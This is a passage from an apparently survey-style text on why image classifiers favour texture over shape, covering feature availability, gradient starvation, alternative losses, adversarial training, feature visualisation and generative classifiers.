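A feature can have advantages other than simplicity. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's *predictivity*, how often it indicates the correct label, from its *availability*, how easily a network can extract it. They generated data from two hidden numbers, which served as the features, and controlled predictivity and availability separately. To make one number more available, they either multiplied its contribution to the input by a constant or passed only the other number through layers of a random network.

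When both numbers indicated the correct label 90% of the time, networks relied more on the more available one. With a large enough difference in availability, they did so even when that number was right less often than the other. Because even the best classifier uses both numbers to some degree, the researchers measured each network's reliance on them relative to that classifier's. Deeper networks deviated more from the best classifier, and ReLU networks deviated more than linear ones, which were nearly unbiased.

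That last result seems to conflict with the toy example, in which a linear classifier relied on surface because the surface number was three times as large. But the data differ. When neither feature predicts the label perfectly, the two classes overlap and cross-entropy has a single best linear classifier, so multiplying a feature by ten only divides its weight by ten. In the toy example, many classifiers fit equally well, and the scale of the features affects which one gradient descent finds.

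Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues also derived a condition for very wide networks with one hidden layer. Let $a_i$ be the amplification of feature $i$, and let $\mu_i$ be the distance of each class's average from zero, which grows with predictivity. A linear network shows no bias towards either feature. A ReLU network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product

$$a_i\mu_i$$

A feature that is right 90% of the time has $\mu=1.28$, and one that is right 85% of the time has $\mu=1.04$. The network is therefore biased toward the less reliable feature once that feature's amplification is about 1.24 times the other's. The derivation replaces the ReLU network with an approximation and assumes that each class is tightly clustered. It gives only the direction of the bias, and the size could be tiny.

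The team's image experiments are closer to the question of texture. They drew a circle and a square whose colours each predicted the label, and made the circle larger. A ResNet-18 relied more on the circle, and when the difference in size was large enough, it did so even if the circle was less predictive. They then trained a ResNet-18 to identify the type of bird in Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The network relied on the background more than was justified by how well it predicted the label. Covering parts of the background, removing its colour or enlarging the bird improved accuracy on birds on mismatched backgrounds.

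### Gradient starvation

Cross-entropy offers one explanation of how an available feature keeps a network from learning others. For two classes, suppose $m$ is the score in favour of the correct class, $x_j$ is the value of feature $j$ in an example with label $y=\pm1$, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. In a linear classifier, gradient descent on that example changes the feature's weight by

$$\Delta w_j=\eta\,\frac{y\,x_j}{1+e^{m}}$$

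The factor $1/(1+e^m)$ is the probability that the classifier assigns to the wrong class. It depends on the total score, so once one feature makes the score large, the learning signal shrinks for every other feature in the same example.

| Score $m$ | Remaining error $1/(1+e^m)$ | Signal compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 4 times weaker |
| 4 | 0.018 | 28 times weaker |
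| 8 | 0.00034 | 1,500 times weaker |

In the toy example, surface has the value 3 and outline the value 1 in a picture of class A. If gradient descent takes small steps from zero weights, then when the score reaches 4, surface contributes 3.6 of it and outline 0.4. Without surface, outline would contribute about 1.6 after the same number of steps. Outline is equally predictive in both cases, but its weight grows only about a quarter as much when surface is present, because surface reduces the error first.

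The name *gradient starvation* comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which describes how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) proved a theorem about this effect in very wide networks, whose output changes almost linearly with the weights. They define features as independent directions in which the training data can move the network, each with a strength. If two features overlap slightly in the examples, strengthening the stronger one lowers the trained network's response to the weaker one.

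The theorem covers cross-entropy with weight decay, so it does not isolate the effect of the loss. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues also object that "strength" mixes predictivity (how well a feature predicts the label) with availability (how easily the network can extract it). A network could therefore favor a strong feature because it predicts the label better.

Pezeshki and colleagues illustrated the effect with points on a plane in two curved clusters. When a straight line could not separate the clusters, a ReLU network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When they shifted the clusters slightly so that a straight line just fit between them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary ran very close to the points. Longer training, weight decay, dropout, batch normalisation and Adam all failed to restore the curved boundary.

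The result for Adam differs from that of Vasudeva and colleagues, whose network used both dimensions when trained with Adam but only one when trained with gradient descent. They also report that Adam made networks more robust to misleading features. The two studies used different artificial data, so Adam may help only with some arrangements of the classes.

### Features that do not share an error

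Starvation happens because the features contribute to the same score, so learning one reduces the error that would drive learning of the others. This would not happen if each feature had its own output and its own loss. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks this way in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, and easy features still dominated.

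In the simplest experiment, a network had to copy a single input to one output and indicate on another whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. It learned both tasks perfectly, but the copied input explained far more of the variation in activity just before the output than the odd-or-even feature did. The copied input's share kept growing long after the network had mastered that easier task, especially while it was learning the harder one.

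The gap arises partly because the network learns the easy feature first. When Lampinen and colleagues trained it on the hard feature before adding the easy one, the gap narrowed but did not close. The gap also arises because the network can compute a complicated feature in several ways, so the feature's variation can be spread over intermediate results. When they counted every pattern of the four relevant inputs and also trained the hard feature first, the gap disappeared. *Representation biases* (2025) gives the same two reasons and cites similar biases in larger models trained on more natural data.

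The network's activity varied most along two directions, and both separated examples only by the easy feature. A researcher who looked for interpretable features only in these directions would miss the hard feature, although the network used it for half of its task. Lampinen and colleagues found similar biases in single units. A count of clear detectors may therefore overrepresent concepts that are easy to compute, even if others matter just as much to the network's answers.

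The feature that is easiest to learn does not always dominate. Lampinen and colleagues trained convolutional networks to report an object's colour, texture and shape at once. Both plain networks and ResNets, which add each block's input to its output, learned colour fastest and shape slowest. Colour explained the most variation in the plain networks, but shape explained the most in the ResNets. When the images contained three objects and each question had only two possible answers, both kinds of network favoured colour and texture over shape.

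Measures of how easy a feature is to learn do not always agree. Shape was the slowest feature to learn in these experiments, but texture was the hardest to decode from Hermann and Lampinen's untrained networks. Anyone predicting which cue a network will rely on therefore has to specify the measure used, and in the ResNets learning speed predicted the wrong cue.

### Changing the loss

In the toy example, changing the loss alone cannot change which feature the classifier favors. Gradient descent from zero moves the weights in the same direction for any loss that depends only on the score. With a squared loss that aims for a score of 1, the weights end at 0.1 for outline and 0.3 for surface, and the classifier still relies on surface to label the new picture. The loss can make a difference when some examples don't fit the pattern or when the network is nonlinear.

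Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples, each made up of 300 numbers. One number always gave the correct label. A second, ten times as large, gave it 90% of the time, and the other 298 were random noise. The classifier labelled every training example correctly, but its accuracy fell below 40% on data where the second number gave the wrong label 90% of the time. It had used the large, unreliable number for most training examples and memorised the examples where that number was wrong from their noise, although the reliable number alone would have been enough.

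They trace this to the maximum-margin bias of gradient descent on cross-entropy. Relying on the large but unreliable number keeps the weights small, and the classifier can use the noise to fit the few exceptions. They prove that the maximum-margin classifier depends more on the unreliable number when that number is large enough, the exceptions are few and there is enough noise.

Their remedy is to change the loss so that it stops rewarding ever larger scores. One version is *spectral decoupling*, which Pezeshki and colleagues had proposed against gradient starvation. It adds a penalty on the squared output:

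$$\mathcal{L}=\log(1+e^{-m})+\frac{\lambda}{2}m^2$$

The other three versions also rise again once the score passes some value, which pushes all examples towards the same score. In the artificial data, a linear classifier that gives every example exactly the same score can use only the reliable number, provided there are more examples than inputs.

Puli and colleagues compared the losses on three real tasks: predicting hair colour in celebrity photographs (CelebA), bird type in Waterbirds, and toxicity in online comments. The table gives accuracy on the worst group, such as waterbirds on land, averaged over two runs.

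| Loss | Hair colour (%) | Birds (%) | Comments (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 72.8 | 70.8 | 60.1 |
| Spectral decoupling | 81.4 | 80.5 | 69.9 |
| Logarithmic penalty on large outputs | 82.8 | 78.2 | 68.4 |
| Damped score | 79.4 | 78.6 | 69.6 |
| Reversed slope above a threshold | 81.1 | 75.9 | 67.8 |

All four alternatives did better than cross-entropy on every task. This is good evidence that the loss affects how strongly a network relies on a shortcut, even with only two runs. But the optimiser's settings also matter, since cross-entropy's result on the hair-colour task varied by more than 20 points with the learning rate and weight decay. Pezeshki and colleagues had reported a much larger improvement from spectral decoupling on this task, from 40.4% to 83.2%. The two studies' results differ mostly in the cross-entropy baseline, so some of the original gain may reflect how carefully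 each team tuned it.

Pezeshki and colleagues' other main result should be read with similar caution. They coloured handwritten digits so that colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of the training images, then reversed the relationship in the test images. Spectral decoupling raised test accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%. However, a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so shape could predict at most 75% of them. Cross-entropy had favoured the more predictive cue, as it should. The network trained with spectral decoupling also learned colour, but with less confidence, and shape could outweigh colour when the two disagreed. The researchers chose the settings using the test images, and they present the result only as a test of how much control the method gives.

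The two teams disagree about why the penalty works. Puli and colleagues point out that the penalty helps in their linear example even though the example violates an assumption behind the starvation theorem. They prefer the explanation based on equal scores.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, argue that maximum margins can't be the whole explanation either, because shortcuts persist under squared loss, which has no such bias. In their linear model the data form clusters, and most examples belong to clusters where the shortcut works. If the cluster centres are at right angles and at distance 1 from zero, the best classifier gives the direction of a cluster containing a share $\pi$ of the data a weight of size

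$$|w|=\frac{\pi}{\sigma^2+\pi}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance within clusters. Suppose one cluster has 45% of the data and another has 5%. With a variance of 0.01, the weights are 0.98 and 0.83. With a variance of 0.5, they are 0.47 and 0.09, so the larger cluster's direction counts five times as much. Lim and colleagues also prove that a very strong output penalty turns the cross-entropy solution into the squared-loss one, shortcut included.

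These results are compatible with those of Puli and colleagues, whose reliable feature did not vary within a class, so a classifier using it could give every example exactly the same score. When every feature is noisy, no classifier can do that, and the common cue keeps an advantage under either loss.

### Texture as the more available cue

AlexNet and ResNet-50 favoured shape over texture when trained on Trifeature, but both favour texture after training on ImageNet. The label loss was cross-entropy in both cases, so neither the loss nor the architecture can determine which cue a network favours. The difference plausibly comes from the images. Trifeature has ten simple outlines that are always fully visible. ImageNet's objects appear in many poses and are often only partly visible after cropping, while small patches are enough to predict most of the labels, as BagNets show. Texture also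 tends to repeat across an object, so it covers a large area.

Augmenting images with blur and noise raised shape bias, which fits this account because both make fine texture harder to extract. But these augmentations may also have changed how well texture predicts the labels. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues could separate availability from predictivity because they generated their own data. No one has measured both for shape and texture in ImageNet.

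The loss would then matter mainly after a network has found the easier cue. Under cross-entropy, a network that already identifies a cat by its fur gets little further training signal from the cat's outline. A loss that limits the network's scores might make the network rely more on the outline, as it did for birds against their backgrounds. Training ImageNet networks with these losses and testing them on cue-conflict pictures would show whether the same holds for shape and texture.

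## Adversarial training, which changes both properties

Researchers have also changed the loss on full ImageNet through *adversarial training*, which affects both how recognisable the features look and how networks classify images whose shape and texture conflict.

Adversarial training was originally meant to protect networks against *adversarial examples*, which are images with changes too small for people to notice that make a network give a wrong answer. In *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) tested a standard ResNet-50 that classified 76.1% of ordinary ImageNet images correctly, but only 0.35% after small, deliberate changes to the pixels.

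Adversarial training minimises the loss at the worst allowed change to each image:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights and $\Delta$ is the set of allowed changes. Training approximates the inner maximum by taking a few gradient steps on the pixels to raise the loss, pulling the image back whenever the change exceeds the limit. It then updates the weights using the altered image. This resembles augmentation, but the alterations depend on the network's current weights, so they change throughout training.

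### The linear case

For a linear classifier, the worst change has an exact formula. Let the score be $w\cdot x+b$ and the label $y=\pm1$, so the score in favour of the correct class is $m=y(w\cdot x+b)$. Suppose the attack can change each input number by at most $\varepsilon$. Changing number $i$ by $\delta_i$ changes $m$ by $y\,w_i\delta_i$, which is at worst $-\varepsilon|w_i|$. Adding up these worst cases gives a loss of

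$$\log\!\big(1+e^{-(m-\varepsilon\|w\|_1)}\big),\qquad \|w\|_1=\sum_i|w_i|$$

The attack therefore lowers every score by $\varepsilon$ times the $L_1$ norm of the weights, which makes adversarial training a form of explicit regularisation. If the limit applies to the overall length of the change instead, the $L_2$ norm replaces the $L_1$ norm. This penalty mainly affects the direction of the weights and, unlike weight decay, doesn't stop them from growing. Doubling all the weights doubles both $m$ and the penalty, which still lowers the loss on any example that the classifier gets right under attack.

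For example, suppose a picture of class A has one large number, 1, and a hundred small ones, each 0.1. A picture of class B has the same numbers with negative signs. The table compares two classifiers under an attack with $\varepsilon=0.2$.

| Weights | Score $m$ | $L_1$ norm | Score under attack | Loss under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on the large number, 0.1 on each small one | 2 | 11 | −0.2 | 0.80 |
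| 2 on the large number, 0 on the small ones | 2 | 2 | 1.6 | 0.18 |

The ordinary loss is 0.13 for both rows. Gradient descent from zero moves in the direction of the first row, which gets half its score from the small numbers. The attack can reverse the sign of every small number, so adversarial training favours the second row.

Nothing in this formula favours shape. In the earlier toy example, outline has the value 1 and surface the value 3. An attack with $\varepsilon=0.5$ reduces these to 0.5 and 2.5, so adversarial training would give surface five times the weight of outline instead of three. Adversarial training would make a network rely more on shape only if the attack damages texture more than shape.

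### Predictive patterns that people can't see

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that real photographs contain many patterns like the small numbers in this example. They call a feature $f$ *useful* if $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)]>0$, meaning that it correlates with the label. It is *robustly useful* if the correlation remains positive under the worst allowed change to each image. A *non-robust feature* is useful but not robustly useful. The standard loss rewards any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it.

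To test this, they changed each training image slightly so that a standard network assigned it to a different class, then labelled the image with that class. A picture of a dog might be labelled "cat", although people would still see only a dog. They trained new networks on these images and tested the networks on ordinary, correctly labelled images.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | Restricted ImageNet accuracy (%) |
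|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Changed, with new labels chosen at random | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Changed, with the same new label for every image of a class | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Restricted ImageNet groups some ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, such as dogs and birds. The last row works like a cue-conflict test. If every dog has the label "cat" in training, a network can learn that label from the visible dog or from the faint cat pattern. On an ordinary dog picture, relying on the visible dog would give the wrong answer, "cat", so the 43.7% accuracy must come largely from patterns that people hardly notice.

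Non-robust features also depend on the data. Ilyas and colleagues built another training set by adjusting unrelated images until each one produced nearly the same response in an adversarially trained network's last hidden layer as a chosen original. Ordinary training on these images produced a network with considerable robustness. When they built the set with a standard network instead, a network trained on it was accurate but had almost no robustness. The standard loss can therefore produce a fairly robust network if the images contain few useful non-robust patterns, although making such images required an adversarially trained network.

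This explanation doesn't cover every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues cite Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples from which a new network can't learn anything useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and treats them separately. Ilyas and colleagues also cite Goh, who found that a little visible information leaks into the randomly relabelled images, but it accounts for little of the accuracy. The word "invisible" may also be too strong. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes experiments in which people guessed the computer's label well above chance for most of the adversarial images tested.

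*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) finds useful non-robust features in medical images, where they look like noise when isolated. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test photographs on which robust networks do better than standard ones, and attributes the standard networks' errors to non-robust features. It also cites a 2023 argument that these features are useful only under supervised objectives. If that is right, networks trained on tasks other than predicting labels would not benefit from using them.

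Non-robust features differ from texture, however. People can easily see a texture such as elephant skin, and a barely noticeable change to the pixels leaves most of it intact. Whether adversarial training reduces texture bias therefore has to be tested separately.

### Making a picture of a unit

*Feature visualisation* creates an image meant to show what a unit responds to. It starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels to increase the unit's activity, while the network's weights stay fixed. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, report that without further constraints this produces an image full of noise and fine, meaningless patterns that the unit responds to strongly. They think these patterns are closely related to adversarial examples. The network's architecture also seems to be part of the cause, because pooling and convolutions that skip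 positions create checkerboard patterns in the gradient.

To get recognisable images, researchers add a *prior*, which is an assumption about what images should look like. Olah and colleagues describe three kinds:

- **Penalising fine detail.** The procedure blurs the image at each step or penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. This reduces noise but also discourages real edges.
- **Requiring stability.** The procedure shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes keep the unit active.
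- **Using a learned model of images.** A second network restricts the result to realistic images. The pictures look the most like photographs, but it can be unclear which parts come from the unit and which from the second network.

Even a clear picture can mislead about what a unit responds to. For one unit, the procedure produced an image resembling the top of a dog's head, with eyes. When Olah and colleagues generated several different images at once, some had no eyes, and the unit turned out to respond mostly to fur texture. One of the photographs that activated it showed a spoon with a similar colour and texture.

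### Recognisable images without a prior

In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) compared ResNet-50s with standard and adversarial training. Starting from photographs or noise, they changed the image to maximise the activation of one unit at a time in the last hidden layer, without any prior. For the standard network, the result often looked much like the starting image or contained patterns that were hard to make out. For the robust network, it showed recognisable features, such as stripes, and the same unit produced the same feature from different starting images. The test photographs that activated the unit most strongly also contained that feature.

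They also tested whether images that produce similar activity have similar content. Starting from one photograph, they changed the pixels until the whole last hidden layer responded as it did to a second photograph. With the standard network, tiny changes were enough, so two pictures that looked completely different could produce nearly identical activity. With the robust network, the altered picture came to resemble the second photograph, and matching the activity closely required much larger changes than those used in training. The resemblance also appeared for objects from classes outside the training set.

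Adversarial training imposes a prior on the network by changing its weights, whereas blurring a visualisation imposes one only on the picture. Blurring can therefore make a unit look more interpretable without changing what the unit does. Ilyas and colleagues argue that priors on the picture hide patterns that a standard network uses. A clear, heavily regularised visualisation of a standard network is thus weak evidence that the standard loss produced an interpretable unit.

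Engstrom and colleagues' results are better evidence about the network, but they rely mostly on example pictures rather than a test of how often people recognise the features. Both kinds of network were also trained with weight decay and data augmentation, so the experiment shows the effect of adding adversarial training to an already regularised network.

### Gradients that follow what people see

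Visualisation works by following gradients, so the gradients of robust networks should also look more meaningful. The gradient of a class score with respect to the pixels shows which small changes would raise that score fastest. Researchers call this gradient *perceptually aligned* if it follows features that people associate with the class.

Ilyas and colleagues explain this alignment with two bell-shaped clusters of data, centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$ with covariance $\Sigma$. The best standard classifier has its gradient in the direction $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, so it gives a large weight to any input with little variation, however small that input is. Adversarial training leaves $\mu$ unchanged but replaces $\Sigma$ with approximately

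$$\Sigma_r=\tfrac12\Sigma+\tfrac1\lambda I+\sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma+\tfrac14\Sigma^2}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ falls as the attack gets stronger. Suppose one input has mean 1 and variance 1, and another has mean 0.1 and variance 0.01. They are equally good at separating the classes, but the standard classifier gives the second ten times the weight of the first. With $\lambda=10$, the robust classifier gives it only 0.87 times the weight. Its gradient is therefore closer to the line between the two class averages, which is the direction that turns a typical member of one class into a typical member of the other.

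Aligned gradients don't require adversarial training. *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2019) also found them with *randomised smoothing*, which makes a classifier robust by combining its answers to many noisy copies of an image. Conversely, *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* (Ganz, Kawar and Elad, 2022) found that adding a training objective that directly rewards aligned gradients made networks significantly more robust.

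More robustness doesn't always improve alignment. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) finds aligned gradients in accurate, moderately robust networks but not in weakly or excessively robust ones. On small ImageNet images, pushing robustness too far reduced both accuracy and alignment. The proposed explanation is that gradients align when a network ignores changes that make an image unrealistic but still responds to changes between realistic images.

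Another possible reason robust networks are easier to interpret is that they have less *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) reports that adversarially trained networks drop non-robust features, leaving less overlap among the rest. It suggests that networks drop these features because an attack can flip them and because they interfere more with other features. This is still a hypothesis, and the analysis covers networks that reconstruct their input rather than classify it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes superposition as a cause of adversarial examples.

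### What a visualisation can prove

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) show in *Don't trust your eyes* that a unit's visualisation can be unrelated to how the unit responds to photographs. They added a small circuit to Inception-V1 that detects whether the input is a photograph or an artificial visualisation. Each output unit behaved as before on photographs but responded to something else on visualisations. This let them make the units' visualisations show almost anything, including the Mona Lisa. When they changed the visualisations of the whole last layer, ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

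A network has to be trained this way deliberately, so the researchers also examined an unmodified Inception-V1. If a visualisation of "cat" shows which features of cats the network responds to, it should activate roughly the same units as cat photographs throughout the network. In the first two thirds of the layers, its activations were about as different from those of cat photographs as the activations for photographs of other classes were. The similarity rose only in the last third.

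Geirhos and colleagues also prove that the images that maximise and minimise a unit's activity don't determine its response to other images. In general, one can't tell from those images whether the unit's activity on a new image will be closer to the maximum or the minimum, even if one knows that the unit belongs to a neural network trained to fit its data. They recommend using visualisations to suggest hypotheses but not to confirm them.

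This weakens the evidence from recognisable images, although Engstrom and colleagues partly addressed it by comparing their visualisations with real photographs. The proofs allow an exception for units whose activity is known to change only slowly as the image changes. Adversarial training encourages this slow change near the training images but doesn't guarantee it everywhere. Running the Inception-V1 check on a robust network would show whether the network's visualisations activate the same units as photographs do.

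### Shape and texture after adversarial training

Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared standard and robust ResNet-18s on Caltech-256, a set of object photographs, and Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes. All the networks started from weights trained on ImageNet. Because robust networks are usually less accurate, they also included a standard network undertrained to a similar accuracy. The table shows each network's accuracy on stylised versions of images it had classified correctly. The number after "robust" is the largest change to each pixel allowed during training, on a scale of 0 to 255.

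| Network | Stylised Caltech-256 (%) | Stylised Tiny ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 16.8 | 7.3 |
| Standard, undertrained | 9.8 | 7.2 |
| Robust, 1 | 22.1 | 18.3 |
| Robust, 4 | 21.1 | 20.5 |
| Robust, 8 | 19.8 | 18.8 |

The robust networks did better when the original texture was gone. Their lower accuracy on ordinary images can't explain this, because the undertrained network didn't improve. But training with the strongest attack didn't give the best result on either data set. When Zhang and Zhu cut images into 2 × 2 or 4 × 4 pieces and shuffled them, robust networks generally lost more accuracy than standard ones, which also suggests that they rely more on shape.

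The kind of attack matters too. Zhang and Zhu trained another network against small spatial distortions instead of changes to pixel values. They mapped the pixels to which each network was most sensitive, and this network's maps differed from those of the network trained against pixel changes about as much as a standard network's did. This fits the linear case, where the effect of adversarial training depends on which cues the attack can damage.

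Chen and colleagues then tested networks trained on full ImageNet, and these tests included the cue-conflict pictures. Their attack limited the overall length of the change rather than the change to each pixel. The last three columns show accuracy on altered versions of photographs that both the standard and robust versions of a network had classified correctly.

| Network | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Shape bias (%) | Shuffled pieces (%) | Stylised (%) | Silhouettes (%) |
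|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 26.4 | 34.6 | 6.3 | 7.7 |
| AlexNet, robust | 39.8 | 65.3 | 16.9 | 9.1 | 9.3 |
| GoogLeNet | 69.8 | 25.1 | 49.7 | 13.7 | 10.2 |
| GoogLeNet, robust | 43.6 | 65.6 | 31.2 | 12.5 | 24.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 22.2 | 58.0 | 10.7 | 4.0 |
| ResNet-50, robust | 57.9 | 70.4 | 34.5 | 15.6 | 22.3 |

Shape bias rose by about 40 points or more in every architecture, much more than it varied between similar training runs. The silhouette results are consistent with this. Chen and colleagues say that robust networks also did better on stylised images, but the robust GoogLeNet did slightly worse.

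One possible reason they give for the robustness is that adversarial training makes the filters smoother, which blocks fine noise. This could also make fine texture harder to use, much as blur and noise augmentation do. The filters' average roughness, by their measure, fell from 110 to 64 in AlexNet and from 37 to 23 in GoogLeNet. But it rose slightly in ResNet-50, from 18 to 20, even though ResNet-50 had the largest increase in shape bias. Smoother filters therefore can't fully explain the shift towards shape.

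Kim and colleagues found no such shift on their benchmark, which presents contours and textures separately. Among their 32 ResNet-50s, adversarial training didn't significantly change the balance between the two cues or improve the use of either. The benchmark contains no conflicting cues, so a robust network could still follow shape in a conflict without being any better at recognising contours. But the silhouette results suggest that Chen and colleagues' networks did get better at recognising contours, so the two studies still partly disagree.

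### Fewer object detectors

Adversarial training makes features look more recognisable, but it reduces the number of object detectors that Network Dissection finds. In GoogLeNet, Chen and colleagues counted 20% fewer units for objects and 26% fewer for object parts, but 34% more for textures and 102% more for colours. The adversarially trained AlexNet had 30 fewer dog units and 40 more sky units than the standard one.

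The shape-biased ResNet-50 trained only on stylised images also had fewer object detectors than a standard one. Further training on ordinary ImageNet brought back both the object detectors and the texture bias. Among these networks, those with more object detectors relied less on shape.

A unit's label doesn't determine whether it supports shape or texture answers. Chen and colleagues switched off units one at a time and counted how many shape and texture answers changed on the cue-conflict pictures. In the standard AlexNet, switching off a texture unit changed almost twice as many texture answers as shape answers. In the robust AlexNet, it changed about as many of each. One unit in the standard network was labelled "spiralled", a texture, but it also responded to wheels and clocks and helped the network recognise cars and clocks by their shape.

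## Generative training and training on captions

Adversarial training changes the images a classifier has to get right, but the classifier still has a *discriminative* objective, meaning it learns only the probability of each label given an image. A network with a *generative* objective learns the probability of the image itself. It has to account for the whole image, including the outline, whereas a discriminative network can ignore anything that doesn't help separate the classes. A generative network might therefore depend less on texture.

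### How an image generator classifies

A text-to-image generator turns a written description (a *prompt*) into a picture. It doesn't output class labels, but *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) used Bayes' rule to get labels from three generators. If every class is equally likely beforehand, the probability of class $y$ given image $x$ is proportional to $p(x\mid y)$, the probability that the generator assigns to the image under that class's prompt. So the best label is the one whose prompt makes the image most probable. Every prompt had the form "A bad photo of a dog".

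Two of the generators, Imagen and Stable Diffusion, are *diffusion models*, which learn to remove random noise from pictures. A diffusion model doesn't give $p(x\mid y)$ directly, but its errors in removing noise provide an approximation. Jaini and colleagues added noise of a random strength $t$, between 0 and 1, to the test image. The model then reconstructed the image once under each prompt, and they measured how far each reconstruction was from the original. After many repetitions, the answer is the class with the smallest weighted average error:

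$$\hat y=\arg\min_y\ \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\Big[w_t\,\|x-\tilde x(x_t,y,t)\|^2\Big],\qquad w_t=e^{-7t}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the noise, $x_t$ is the noisy image and $\tilde x$ is the reconstruction. The weight $w_t$ is a rule of thumb that makes errors at low noise count more. It is 0.50 at $t=0.1$ and 0.03 at $t=0.5$.

In a made-up example, a picture has the shape of a dog and the texture of a clock. At $t=0.1$, the error is 10 under the dog prompt and 9.9 under the clock prompt, because the clock prompt helps a little with the fine detail. At $t=0.5$, the errors are 40 and 60, because the clock prompt leads to the wrong outline. The weighted totals are 6.2 for "dog" and 6.7 for "clock", so the answer is "dog". The large error in the outline outweighs the small advantage in the texture, even though the weights favour low noise.

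Parti, the third generator, represents a picture as a sequence of tokens and predicts them one after another, as a language model predicts words. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens gives $p(x\mid y)$ without added noise.

The table shows each generator's shape bias on the cue-conflict pictures and its accuracy over 17 sets of altered images, including sketches, silhouettes and blurred photographs.

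| Generator | Method | Input size (pixels) | Shape bias (%) | Accuracy on altered images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen | Diffusion on pixels | 64 × 64 | 99 | 71 |
| Stable Diffusion | Diffusion on a compressed image | 512 × 512 | 93 | 69 |
| Parti | Token by token | 256 × 256 | 92 | 58 |

People have an average shape bias of 96%, and individuals range from 92% to 99%. All three generators fall within this range, although nobody trained them to classify.

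The method doesn't work with every generator. Jaini and colleagues also tried Muse, which generates a picture by filling in hidden parts, and its accuracy on ordinary photographs was close to chance. When Muse couldn't generate a convincing picture of a class, it returned something close to the original image, so that class had the smallest error and the method chose it.

### What else differs from an ordinary classifier

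The generators differ from a ResNet-50 in much more than their objective. Imagen learned from about 860 million images, while ImageNet has 1.2 million. The generators' training images came with text, which can describe a whole scene, whereas an ImageNet classifier gets one class label per image. A language encoder processes the text. The generators also have different architectures and many more weights, with 3 billion in the version of Parti that Jaini and colleagues tested. Their inputs range from 64 pixels across for Imagen to 512 for Stable Diffusion, compared with the usual 224 for a ResNet-50.

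Jaini and colleagues acknowledge most of these differences and say they can't attribute the results to any single factor. BigBiGAN's encoder, which learned from ImageNet images without labels, had a shape bias of 32%, far below those of the three text-to-image generators.

### Noise as the cause

Diffusion models process noisy images throughout training, a difference that is easy to test on an ordinary classifier. Jaini and colleagues suspected that this noise makes the models rely on coarse structure. Large areas of light and dark account for most of the variation in ordinary photographs, and fine detail for little, so noise that is equally strong at every scale hides the fine detail first. Across about 60 models, those better at recognising blurred images also tended to have a higher shape bias (correlation 0.59).

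To test the effect of noise directly, they trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet labels and added diffusion-style noise to the images. A training image $x$ became

$$a\,x+\sqrt{1-a^2}\;\epsilon$$

with a new random value of $a$ between 0 and 1 each time. The distribution of $a$ favoured high values, so most images kept much of their content.

| ResNet-50 | Shape bias (%) | Accuracy on altered images (%) |
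|---|---|---|
| Standard | 21 | 56 |
| Noise in training only | 57 | 57 |
| Noise in training and testing | 78 | 43 |

A discriminative objective can therefore produce a strong shape bias when the images are noisy. The middle row is the most informative because shape bias rose by 36 points with no loss of accuracy on altered images. In the last row, accuracy fell well below the standard network's, and some of the further increase in shape bias may come from texture answers turning into wrong answers. The noise-trained network also trained for 300 epochs instead of the usual 90. Longer training can itself raise shape bias, so the noise may not account for all 36 points.

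Jaini and colleagues conclude that diffusion-style training is a crucial factor, but in this experiment they changed only the data augmentation. Noise also can't explain Parti's 92%, because Parti isn't a diffusion model.

### Blurring the test images

A simpler explanation may be Imagen's input size. Shrinking an image to 64 × 64 pixels removes fine detail, so much of the texture in a cue-conflict picture never reaches Imagen. This is a form of *low-pass filtering*, which keeps gradual changes across an image and removes rapid ones. Blurring has nearly the same effect.

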